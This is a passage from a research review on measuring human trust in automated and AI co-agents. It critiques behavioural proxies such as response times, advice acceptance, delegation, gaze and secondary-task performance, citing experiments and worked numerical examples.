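A cue can be wrong about whether an event is coming, as well as about when. The main evidence on how this affects response times comes from experiments with alarms. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) interrupted a tracking task with warnings and varied the share that were true. Participants earned bonuses for tracking accurately and for responding quickly to warnings. They responded quickly when a large share of the warnings were true, and mostly slowly when only a small share were. At intermediate shares, response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow.

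In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that responses were mostly fast when at least 39% of the warnings were true and mostly slow at 25%. In the range where response times formed two clusters, an average would represent a response that few people made.

Getty and colleagues found that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the bonuses and penalties, so response speed may reflect those incentives rather than trust, even though false alarms ought to reduce trust. Suppose that a fast response to a true alarm gains B points and an unnecessary interruption loses K points. If p is the share of true alarms, responding fast gains points on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × K, or p > K/(K + B). This threshold is 50% if B equals K, and 25% if B is three times K. An experimenter could therefore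 make slow responders respond fast by raising the bonus, without changing the alarms or anyone's opinion of them.

How often people respond has a similar problem. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none. If all errors are equally serious, matching can be a worse strategy than responding to every alarm. When three-quarters of the alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

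Manzey and colleagues found more all-or-nothing behaviour. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 10 to 90% of alarms were true, depending on the condition. When at most half of the alarms were true, the average response rate rose with the share of true alarms, which looked like matching. However, of the 35 students in these conditions, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, three responded to nearly all of them, and the other 16 fell in between.

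The experimenters had told every student exactly how often the alarm system was right and wrong, so students in the same condition had the same information. They still behaved in opposite ways. They may have differed in trust, or they may have agreed about the alarms but followed different rules for deciding under uncertainty. Their response rates can't distinguish these explanations.

A slow response can also mean that the person is checking. When Manzey and colleagues let people check an alarm against other data in a second experiment, far fewer true and false alarms went unanswered. Making the check more laborious did not change this improvement, but adding another task did. When Wickens and Colcombe raised the ratio of false alarms to misses from 1:1 to 4:1, pilots took about a second longer to respond, but only if the flying task they were doing at the same time was easy. They also point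 out that waiting helps in this task, because the paths of two aircraft become clearer with time.

For tasks with many similar choices, psychologists can use evidence-accumulation models to break response times into components. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* explains that, in these models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. A high threshold makes choices slower and more accurate, while a starting point closer to one option represents a prior preference for it. Researchers estimate the threshold and starting point from the full distribution of choices and response times. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes such a model for people who receive automated advice.

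*A race to belief* (2025) applies the approach to choices between an AI and a human informant. It separates the rate at which evidence builds up from caution, prior preference and time not spent on the decision. A prior preference for the AI is a better candidate measure of trust than total response time. However, participants used a slider to show which informant they preferred in a described situation, so they did not have to depend on either one to complete a task. The models would also need some adaptation for the Frost Hollow, where the person decides when to leave rather than which of two options to choose.

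### Instant advice and delayed advice

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, argue that the speed of an AI's advice determines the kind of mistakes people make when using it. In virtual reality, 17 people looked down from a drone in poor light and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's classification. In half the blocks, the advice came instantly and was right 78% of the time. In the other half, it came after 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

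| | Instant advice, 78% accurate | Delayed advice, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers when the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Difference | 36.9 points | 29.2 points |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produced "blind compliance", whereas delayed advice made people hesitate. "Blind" is too strong, because people given wrong instant advice still answered correctly half the time. There were only two possible answers, so if they had followed the advice blindly, they would almost always have been wrong.

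The difference in the last row is a rough counterpart of the weight w, because it shows how far people's answers moved with the advice. The instant advice had more influence even though it was less accurate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if influence depended only on well-founded trust. But speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The delay also gave people less opportunity to use the advice, since anyone who answered within 0.9 seconds had not seen it yet, and the longest delay left only 0.9 seconds to take it in and respond. Some of the people who seemed to resist wrong advice may have answered before it appeared.

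The experiment provides only indirect evidence about response times. Baker and colleagues trained a program to tell from brain recordings whether a person was looking at a target. The program could exclude trials with responses slower than a cut-off, and it selected the cut-off that made targets and non-targets easiest to distinguish. With instant advice it usually selected a strict cut-off, such as 0.8 seconds, and with delayed advice it selected 1.2 seconds, 1.5 seconds or no limit. These cut-offs show which trials were most useful for classification, and Baker and colleagues report neither the average response times in the two conditions nor any ratings of trust.

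The program also used only the first 0.8 seconds of the brain recordings after the marker appeared. If the delay began at that moment, as the description suggests, this period ended before the delayed advice arrived, so the data used can't show a conflict caused by it. The descriptions of the workload conflict, with one passage describing it as high throughout and another describing alternating blocks of low and high workload. Alternating workload might have affected the comparison between the two kinds of advice.

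### Hands on the wheel

Instructions can change what people do around a cue as much as payoffs can. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) analysed videos of 25 drivers in a simulated automated car that came close to a collision eight times. They coded the drivers' hand positions every half-second, from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to 0.5 seconds after it. The scale ran from 1 (both hands at rest away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel). Following earlier work, they took a high score as a sign of low trust.

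The car behaved the same way for everyone, but the team gave the drivers different instructions. They told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brakes. They told the other group that the simulation would handle all the driving, but that they had to be ready to take over if the system asked. The first group averaged 3.60 on the hand scale and the second 2.45. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly on either the Jian or the Chancey questionnaire.

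Petkac and colleagues suggest that hand position may capture parts of trust that questionnaires miss. A simpler explanation is that the drivers told to keep their hands on the wheel did so. The researchers acknowledge that instructions may have affected the result, but mention only the second group's instruction to be ready to take over.

The correlations with the questionnaires don't support the trust interpretation either. Only one was significant, and its direction was unexpected. In the second group, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher (r = −0.65). With several correlations and so few drivers, this could easily be due to chance.

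Petkac and colleagues also report that drivers' hands moved up slightly as the alert approached, which they interpret as a gradual loss of trust. The effect was tiny, and its reported p-value of 0.03 doesn't match the corrected degrees of freedom, which give a value of about 0.08. A driver who sees another car closing in also has good reason to get ready to steer, however much they trust the automation.

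### Making timing informative

A fair comparison between two co-agents, or between the start and end of a session, needs matched lead times, which Brenneis and colleagues did not have. Researchers could keep the lead time constant by controlling the cues directly instead of leaving them to a program that is still learning. The lead time would have to be long enough for a person to wait for the cue and still get out of the way.

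Trials without a co-agent are also needed to measure how precisely each person counts and how much caution they apply without a cue. Researchers should spread these trials over the session because people improve with practice. This baseline can be misleading, because people who must rely on their own count may count more carefully than they do with a co-agent. If they stop counting when a co-agent is present because counting is tedious, the cue gets a weight of 1 by default, which may reflect cognitive offloading more than trust.

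Movement time is easier to measure because the researcher can ask the person to walk off the warm spot at a simple "go" signal, several times and from several starting points. How prepared the person is also affects response time. A driver who is busy with another task may take longer than an attentive driver to take over from an automated car, even if the busy driver trusts the car no more.

The most useful addition would be shifting the cue slightly on some gusts, as Hartcher-O'Brien and colleagues did with sound and light. If the cue comes half a second earlier than usual, the poor counter in the illustration should leave 0.45 seconds earlier and the good counter 0.25 seconds earlier. Someone who ignores the cue should leave at the usual time. The person's caution, walking speed and counting habits affect shifted and unshifted gusts alike, so they cancel out when the two are compared.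 The signal-to-exit interval would be misleading here, because it changes most for the person who ignores the cue.

Withholding the cue on a few gusts would test whether a person takes silence to mean that no gust is coming. Someone who has kept their own count will leave the warm spot at about their usual time, while someone waiting for the co-agent's cue will still be there when the wind arrives.

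Both methods make the co-agent less reliable, so researchers who use them often may reduce the trust they are trying to measure. Small shifts do less damage but require many gusts. Suppose that a person's exit times typically vary by one second, and that the cue comes half a second early on 50 gusts and half a second late on another 50. The difference between the two average exit times gives an estimate of w with a standard error of 0.2, which is barely small enough to distinguish the poor counter's 0.9 from the good counter's 0.5. At about fifteen gusts per trial, this would take almost seven five-minute trials. Shifted cues could therefore measure the average weight a person gives the co-agent over a session, but not the gust at which they changed their mind.

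## How closely do accepting, delegating and watching follow trust?

Researchers also infer trust from what a person lets the co-agent do. They count how often people accept its advice, switch to its answer, hand it a task or overrule it, and some record how much people look at it. These measures are easy to collect and need no model of how people keep time, but each can change while trust stays the same.

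### What each behaviour records

A person counts as accepting advice when their final answer matches the AI's, which can happen even if the advice had no influence. Suppose a person and an AI each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 58% of the questions (both right on 49%, both wrong on 9%) even if the person never looks at the advice. If practice and further training bring both of them up to 80%, they will agree on 68%. A researcher who used acceptance to measure trust would report an increase in trust, although the person was still ignoring the AI.

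Counting switches avoids this problem. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the person adopts the AI's answer, counting only those where their first answer differed from it. This rate still depends on how sure the person was to begin with. If two people both believe the AI is right 75% of the time, one who is 60% sure of their own answer has good reason to switch, while one who is 90% sure has none. The method also needs a pause for the first answer, which a continuous task such as waiting for the wind in the Frost Hollow doesn't have.

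Delegation means handing over a task that the person could do themselves. It shows that they prefer the co-agent's work to their own at that moment, but the reason may be how they see the co-agent or how they feel about doing the task themselves. The Frost Hollow participant was eager to stop counting partly because he found it tiring and dull.

Ranes and colleagues define overriding as taking manual control, even when the automation is accurate. A simple count of overrides reflects attention as well as distrust. If a co-agent makes ten mistakes, a person watching closely might notice and correct eight, while someone busy elsewhere might notice and correct two. The first person has overridden the co-agent four times as often, but both corrected every mistake they saw. Overriding a correct action is better evidence of distrust, although the person may also have misread the situation or wanted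 some practice.

### A weak relation across people

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the evidence and found that the average correlation between trust ratings and dependence across people was quite low. The paper uses "dependence" for reliance in the broad sense, including both compliance and reliance on silence. The low correlation suggests that these behaviours are not good substitutes for trust.

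Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists 25 correlations from a review of how trust ratings relate to behaviour. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15. At that average, differences in trust would account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour (0.15² ≈ 0.02). Eight of the correlations are negative, and the highest comes from an experiment with six people.

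No single behaviour tracks trust ratings much more closely than the others. In Patton's list, the ten correlations for compliance average 0.13, the nine for reliance on silence average 0.21, and the six for turning on automation average 0.07. These differences are too small to rank the behaviours, especially as some groups of people contributed several correlations. Poor measurement doesn't explain the weak relation, because even if random error made up 30% of the variation in both the ratings and the behaviour, correcting for it would raise the average correlation only from 0.15 to 0.21.

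Behaviour seems to follow trust more closely when researchers change the automation itself. Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied how often the automation was right, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Behaviour therefore changes in the same direction as trust, as a proxy must, but by less. At that ratio, an improvement in a co-agent that raised trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale would raise the share of advice people accept by only ten percentage points. With equally noisy measures, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many observations.

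Even this result doesn't establish that the behaviour follows the attitude. People can see that a co-agent is right more often, and this may affect their trust ratings and their decisions separately. Ratings and reliance would then rise together when the co-agent improved, but another change, such as in workload, could affect one without the other.

### Seventeen aviators and four tasks

Ranes and colleagues compared trust ratings with several behaviours in a US Army study dated November 2025. Seventeen aviators, averaging almost 2,200 flight hours, each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes. In every trial they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation whenever they liked, which the researchers counted as delegation. If their performance on a task fell below a threshold,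 a prompt suggested automating it, and following the prompt counted as compliance. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. After each trial, the aviators rated their trust on the Jian checklist.

The aviators' trust ratings did not predict delegation (p = 0.99), compliance (p = 0.39) or the share of time for which they kept the automation on (p > 0.48). Delegation varied much more with the type of task. Over the 68 trials, the aviators delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow prompts when they rated their workload higher. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

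The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that 70% reliability may already have been good enough for people with four tasks to manage. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference in a five-minute trial. If so, neither their trust nor their behaviour had a reason to change, and the experiment was a poor test of whether the two change together. Ranes and colleagues don't report whether the trust ratings differed between the two reliability levels.

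The ratings were also less specific than the behaviour. An aviator gave one set of answers for the whole trial, but might have trusted the automation with tracking and not with communications, in which case no single rating could predict both decisions. The Jian checklist may also have contributed to the result, since Yamani and colleagues found it only weakly related to Chancey's scale.

Seventeen people are too few to show that trust and use are unrelated. In a simple correlation across 17 people, a p-value of 0.48 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.61. This interval includes no relation, the weak one that Patton found and a fairly strong one. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Ranes and colleagues used models that include all four trials from each aviator, which may give a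 narrower interval, but they report only p-values for the effects of trust on behaviour. The sample does make it unlikely that trust and use correlate at 0.8 or 0.9 across people, and they would need to agree about that closely for one to replace the other.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone may misrepresent an operator's trust, and they recommend measuring behaviour rather than belief. But if trust is an attitude, as they define it, a gap between ratings and behaviour is at least as much of a problem for the behavioural measures. The aviators who followed prompts under heavy workload may have done so because they needed the help.

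### Changes within one person

A correlation across people can't show whether someone who comes to trust a co-agent more also comes to rely on it more. Two invented people illustrate the difference:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's trust rating | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| First person's use of the co-agent | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Second person's trust rating | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
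| Second person's use of the co-agent | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

The second person gives higher trust ratings but uses the co-agent less, so trust and use are negatively related across the two people. But each person's use rises by ten percentage points whenever their trust rises by one point. Use would be an excellent proxy for tracking trust during a session here, provided that the researcher compared each person only with themselves. In other cases, people who trust the co-agent more can consistently use it more, even though nobody's use changes as their own trust changes.

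The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* come closer to what a session measure needs, because people rated their trust after every decision. Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, and a group of 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, and learned which answer was correct. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. For problems where the person disagreed with the AI, the researchers compared what the person did with the trust rating they had given just before.

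The correlation between the trust rating and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The correlation of 0.95 isn't directly comparable with Patton's average of 0.15, because the researchers calculated it differently. They pooled the decisions of everyone in a group, sorted them by trust rating, and correlated each rating with the switch rate at that rating. Averaging many decisions removes most of the noise. If the chance of switching rose steadily from 30% at a rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, and people used all the ratings equally often, the correlation between ratings and switch rates would be close to 1, but the correlation between individual ratings and individual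 decisions would be only about 0.25. The second correlation is the relevant one for inferring a person's trust from their latest decision.

Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within a person. If one person always rates the AI at 9 and usually switches, and another always rates it at 2 and rarely switches, their pooled data would show a strong correlation even though neither person's rating changes. The two may also differ in ability, and someone who knows little science has good reason both to say that the AI will help them and to adopt its answers. Subtracting each person's average rating and average switch rate before calculating the correlation would remove such stable differences.

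In these experiments people rated their trust before making the decision, so the decision could not have influenced the rating. This is an advantage over most of the other studies, in which people rated their trust afterwards and may have been justifying what they had just done.

The same researchers also showed that reliance can change after a trust rating. When someone's last rating was above 8, the researchers made them wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. The wait reduced over-reliance, even though it provided no new information about the AI. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction, mainly from how often the AI had been right. In 30 new sessions, the best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings, and no method was good at detecting moments of very high or very low trust.

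### Looking at the co-agent less

A person who trusts a co-agent to do its job has less reason to check on it. Eye tracking can record these checks continuously without interrupting the task, so gaze is an attractive measure of how trust changes within a session. Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) reviewed 22 articles and found that, as expected, higher trust went with less looking in about half of them.

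The type of trust may explain part of the disagreement. *Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people worked alongside an automated monitoring task. People who gave higher ratings of performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. Ratings based on Lee and See's other two grounds for trust, process and purpose, showed no such relation. This is plausible, because people can see at a glance whether a system is working properly but not whether its designers had good intentions. If only one kind of trust affects gaze, averaging all three into a single score may hide the relation. Some of the same researchers worked on Yamani's analysis of the questionnaires, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

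Patton averages three correlations between trust and monitoring to get −0.31, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. Two of the correlations, −0.25 and −0.27, come from the same 35 people, and the third, −0.41, comes from six. Weighting them by the number of people gives −0.27. Patton left out an experiment in which 45 people could open more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. People with more trust opened more information (r = 0.35), and including this result changes the unweighted average from −0.31 to −0.14. There is a case for leaving the experiment out, because clicking takes more effort than glancing, but the suggestion that gaze may be the best measure then depends on data from 41 people.

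People may also look at a co-agent to use it. A driver who trusts a navigation system may look at its map often to follow its directions. Researchers therefore have to distinguish looks at the co-agent's advice from looks at the raw information that would show whether the advice is right, because only the latter are clearly checks.

People also look at an automated task less when they have to look at another task. In two experiments that Patton describes, people looked at the automated task less when the workload increased. Trust ratings stayed the same in one experiment, but in the other people looked less even though their trust ratings fell. People might also look less as a session goes on because they are tired or have learned to read the display in fewer glances. Gaze couldn't be used to measure trust in the Frost Hollow, where the co-agent has no display.

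### Self-confidence and workload

People decide whether to rely on a co-agent partly by comparing it with themselves. In Patton's third experiment, 86 people tried to find a hostile ship among 2, 15 or 28 ships by watching how the ships moved. They did the task first alone and then with an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. After that, they chose on each trial whether to use the aid.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
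|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Average trust rating | 3.20 | 3.21 and 3.34 (two groups) | 3.49 |
| Average self-confidence rating | 3.31 | 2.43 and 2.31 (two groups) | 2.17 |

Use of the aid was 33 percentage points higher with 15 ships than with 2. The people who rated their trust in both conditions rated it almost the same, 3.20 and 3.21, while their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. A researcher who measured trust by use of the aid would have reported a large increase in trust where the ratings show none.

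Across all the trials with a choice, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with the difference between the two. In a statistical model that also included the number of ships, trust no longer predicted use, but self-confidence and the number of ships each did. Task difficulty therefore seems to affect use beyond its effect on self-confidence. Like the figures from *Adjust for Trust*, these are limited because they count several blocks of trials from each person and so mix differences between people with changes within each person.

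Self-confidence is a particular problem in single-session studies because it can rise with practice or fall with tiredness while the person's opinion of the AI partner stays the same.

The order in which people learn a task can also affect how often they choose to use an aid. In Patton's first experiment, students dispatched trucks as soon as they were full while also matching package codes. They could use an alert that told them when to dispatch and was right about 86% of the time. Students who first practised without the alert later chose it more often than students who started with it. The average difference between self-confidence and trust was nearly the same in the two groups, 1.00 and 1.03 points, so it doesn't explain the difference in their choices. Patton suggests that starting without the alert made its benefit more obvious.

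Busier people may not always rely more on automation. In the same experiment, making the code-matching task harder lowered performance on both tasks and raised workload ratings, but didn't significantly change how many students chose the alert. This may be because their self-confidence in dispatching trucks didn't change either. In the Army study, by contrast, higher workload went with more compliance. Extra work may increase reliance mainly when people notice that they can't keep up.

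Trust can influence reliance more than self-confidence does. Patton cites an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which reliance depended on trust but not on self-confidence. The automation in that experiment was always present, whereas people in Patton's experiments chose whether to turn it on. Results about accepting a co-agent's cues may therefore not apply to switching the co-agent on, even if researchers call both reliance.

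### Effort, payment and risk

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how effort can lead a sensible person to accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are. A person who accepts the advice avoids the effort of solving the problem. If the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one are the same either way, it pays to accept when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

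Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of solving the problem is worth 1 penny to the person. Avoiding that effort is then worth giving up 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, of accuracy. A person who would be right 80% of the time should therefore accept advice that they believe is right only 64% of the time. Their belief about the AI's accuracy affects the decision, but so do their own ability, the effort and the payment.

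A bonus for solving problems correctly without the AI raises the threshold:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right + (bonus × own chance of being right − effort) / (reward + penalty)

If the 6 pence is split into 3 pence for any correct answer and a 3 pence bonus for solving the problem alone, the same person should reject even a perfect AI. Accepting its answer earns 3 pence, while solving the problem earns an average of 4.8 pence, minus 1 penny for the effort.

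Holstein and colleagues tested these incentives on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and chose either to accept the suggestion or to classify the photograph themselves. The researchers divided the participants into three groups with different payments:

| Payment | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| 6 pence for any correct answer | 50.5% |
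| 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 3 pence for solving it alone | 13.0% |
| 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving it alone when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% |

The AI was the same in all three groups, but changing the payment cut acceptance by more than half. Holstein and colleagues did not report trust ratings, so the bonus may also have affected people's opinion of the AI, perhaps by suggesting that its answers were poor. The payment is still the simpler explanation for most of a difference this large.

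Some of the people who chose to solve the photographs were still following the AI. Their supposedly independent answers matched the AI's suggestion at a rate of 17.3% with the ordinary payment and 45.4% with the bonus on every photograph. Many of these matches must be honest, because a person and an AI will often recognise the same object. But several participants wrote that they had chosen to solve photographs for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. A log of their choices would show very little reliance on the AI, even though they were using its answers.

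A larger penalty for wrong answers makes effort matter less. In the example without a bonus, a 14 pence penalty would reduce the effort term from 1/6 to 1/20, and people would then decide almost entirely by comparing the AI's accuracy with their own. This fits Chancey and Handley's condition that there must be risk for trust to affect behaviour. When nothing is at stake, saving effort can be reason enough to accept advice. However, self-confidence still influences the decision when stakes are higher, and a person may fear blame more for following wrong advice than for making their own mistake, or the reverse.

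People may also rely on a system they don't trust because the alternatives are worse. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their human teachers more than AI but asked the AI for help more often. The AI was available at night, and they could ask it questions without fear of looking incompetent. The students described their own habits, which nobody recorded directly, but their reasons are familiar. In an experiment, the alternative to the co-agent must also stay the same if a change in reliance is to indicate a change in trust.

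### Choosing a proxy

Researchers can deal with many of these rival explanations by keeping workload, payment and stakes constant, and by including trials in which the person works without the co-agent. These trials measure the person's ability at the task but not their confidence in that ability, so a self-confidence rating is still useful. The table compares the proxies, including response time and engagement in a secondary task.

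| Proxy | What it can show | Main rival explanation | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice | How often the person's decisions match the co-agent's | The person would have made the same decision anyway | A first answer before the advice, or similar problems without advice |
| Switching to the AI's answer | Whether advice changed a decision | The person was unsure of their first answer | A confidence rating for the first answer, and comparisons at equal confidence |
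| Handing over a task | Whether the person prefers the co-agent's work to their own at that moment | Low self-confidence, heavy workload, boredom or payment | Trials without the co-agent, constant workload and payment, and self-confidence ratings |
| Overriding the co-agent | Whether the person rejects an action they have noticed | Differences in attention or in the number of mistakes | The same planted mistakes for everyone, with a separate count of overrides of correct actions |
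| Looking at the co-agent less | How often the person checks its work | Another task needs the person's eyes | Constant demands from other tasks, and separate counts of looks at advice and at raw information |
| Response time after a cue | How much the cue affects the timing of an action | Lead time, caution and skill at keeping time | Small shifts in the cue, and trials without the co-agent |
| Engagement in a secondary task | How much attention the person takes away from the primary task | The secondary task is interesting or well paid | The same secondary task and payment with no co-agent and with co-agents of different quality |

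## How does a secondary task measure where attention goes?

The Frost Hollow participant earned about as many points with a co-agent as without one, so his score can't show whether he was counting the seconds or letting his mind wander. Adding a second task, such as mental arithmetic, might show which he was doing. If counting and arithmetic both need attention, a person who has stopped counting should be able to solve more sums. Psychologists have reasoned this way since the 1950s, mostly to find out how demanding a task is. Using this method to measure trust requires extra assumptions about why the person turned to the sums.

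### Attention as a limited supply

In 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow used "resources" to mean the mental facilities that tasks need, such as processing effort and memory capacity. As Smith (2003) explains in *Course Handout*, more resources improve performance on most tasks up to some point and then make no further difference. Norman and Bobrow called a task "resource-limited" below that point and "data-limited" above it. In the Frost Hollow, counting is resource-limited if concentrating makes a person count more evenly. Waiting for the vibration is closer to data-limited, because concentrating on the controller doesn't make the vibration come sooner.

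Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, compared a person doing two tasks to a farmer who divides land, labour and water between corn and rice. The demand of each task depends on its difficulty and on how well the person wants to do it. If the combined demand is within the person's capacity, the person can do both tasks as well as either alone. Beyond that capacity, the person can improve at one task only by getting worse at the other.

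O'Donnell and Eggemeier explain in *Workload Assessment Methodology* that people work harder when a task gets harder, so their performance may stay the same until they run out of capacity. Someone who counts every second may therefore dodge the same gusts as someone who leaves the timing to a co-agent, but the person who counts has less capacity left for anything else.

Capacity may also come in several kinds. Navon and Gopher's *On the economy of the human-processing system* (1979) proposes that people have several mental mechanisms, each with its own capacity. Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* separates perceiving and thinking from acting, verbal from spatial material, and hearing from sight. It also separates the sharp central vision people need for reading from the wider vision that helps them keep a car in its lane.

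A secondary task detects only the demands on resources that it shares with the primary task. O'Donnell and Eggemeier describe three experiments in which people tapped a finger at regular intervals while doing another task. Their tapping became less regular when a tracking task got harder, but not significantly less regular when a memory or display-monitoring task did. A researcher who used tapping to measure the load of the memory task would have missed the increase.

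Wickens also describes a simple model that predicts interference by adding the demands of two tasks to the overlap between them. He and a colleague compared its predictions with data from a driving simulator, with three kinds of road and three ways of presenting a task inside the car. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the variation in how they did the in-car task. These figures are based on averages for only nine conditions, which are easier to predict than individual drivers. The model predicted lane keeping badly, partly because drivers put it ahead of other things. Overlap can indicate how much two tasks will interfere, but which task suffers depends on the person's priorities.

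### The cost of doing two tasks at once

The dual-task cost is the share of their single-task performance that a person loses by doing two tasks together:

dual-task cost = (performance alone − performance together) / performance alone

This version is for scores where higher is better. For errors or response times, the two terms in the numerator swap places. Suppose a person plays five-minute trials of a game like the Frost Hollow and, in some trials, also solves sums they hear through the headset. When they play without the sums, they collect 200 units of heat whether or not they have a co-agent.

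| | Alone | Both tasks, no co-agent | Both tasks, with co-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat collected | 200 | 180 (cost 10%) | 190 (cost 5%) |
| Sums solved | 40 | 16 (cost 60%) | 28 (cost 30%) |

The calculation needs a baseline for each task. Another person might also solve 28 sums during the game but 80 when doing nothing else, a drop of 65%. Without a baseline for the game, researchers couldn't tell whether solving the sums had made the person play worse. O'Donnell and Eggemeier note that many studies fail to measure the primary task alone. With a co-agent, the game needs two baselines, one with the co-agent and one without. If a poor co-agent reduced the heat collected to 190 even without any sums, then 190 in the last column would mean that the sums hadn't reduced it further.

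Some of the drop in performance when a person does two tasks at once comes from the effort of coordinating them, or from being unable to look in two directions at once, rather than from sharing resources. To test whether the tasks compete for resources, researchers can make one harder in steps and see whether performance on the other falls in steps. O'Donnell and Eggemeier consider this pattern strong but not conclusive evidence of competition.

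Navon himself later became more sceptical. His article *Resources* argues that many of the effects psychologists attribute to limited resources would be just as likely without them, and that the concept tends to reinforce itself. Psychologists may infer a shared resource from interference between two tasks and then use the resource to explain the interference. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind but a smaller one for a measure of trust. The measure requires only that doing the sums makes it harder to keep time, which researchers can test directly.

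### Separating priorities from capacity

Sperling and Dosher's *Strategy and Optimization in Human Information Processing* (1986) explains the effect of priorities using the example of a student who takes two overlapping classes. Class A runs from noon to 3 pm and class B from 2 to 4 pm. The student can leave A for B at any time but can't go back, and the exams cover every part of each class equally. A student who leaves at 2 pm scores 67% in A and 100% in B, while one who leaves at 3 pm scores 100% in A and 50% in B. Leaving between those times gives intermediate scores.

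These pairs of marks form a performance operating characteristic (POC), a curve of the best combinations of performance that a person can reach by dividing their resources differently. The best point on the curve depends on the student's goal. A student who wants the highest average should leave at 2 pm, while one who needs at least 80% in both classes has to leave at 2:24. Both students have the same curve. If the college moved class B to 3 pm, the curve itself would change, and a student could get 100% in both classes.

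People can move along such a curve when asked to. Sperling and Dosher report an experiment in which people searched rapidly changing displays for two targets, one among large outer characters and one among inner characters. The researchers told them to give most of their attention to the outside, most to the inside, or equal amounts to both. When the inner characters were small, each gain in finding targets in one area came with an almost equal loss in the other.

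The curves also differed between pairs of searches. With equal attention to both areas, people searching for a numeral in each reached 66% of their single-task performance when the inner characters were small, and 82% when they were large but partly obscured. People searching for a numeral outside and a letter inside reached 54%, close to the 50% they would have reached by doing just one of the two searches on each trial.

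The invented game with sums shows how a POC could help in a study of co-agents. Suppose that the researchers measure performance under three instructions:

| Instruction | No co-agent | With co-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Put the game first | 180 heat, 16 sums | 190 heat, 28 sums |
| Treat both equally | 160 heat, 24 sums | 180 heat, 32 sums |
| Put the sums first | 120 heat, 32 sums | 160 heat, 36 sums |

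If the person goes from 16 to 24 sums while the heat they collect falls from 180 to 160 units, they have moved along the same curve. They have changed their priorities, but neither task has become easier. If they go from 16 to 32 sums and still collect 180 units of heat, they have moved to a higher curve, because the game now takes less of their attention and leaves more for the sums.

Both changes can happen together. A person might go from 180 heat and 16 sums without a co-agent to 160 heat and 36 sums with one. Changing priorities without the co-agent would have given 8 of the 20 extra sums, and the higher curve accounts for the other 12. Someone who saw only the number of sums might attribute all 20 to the co-agent.

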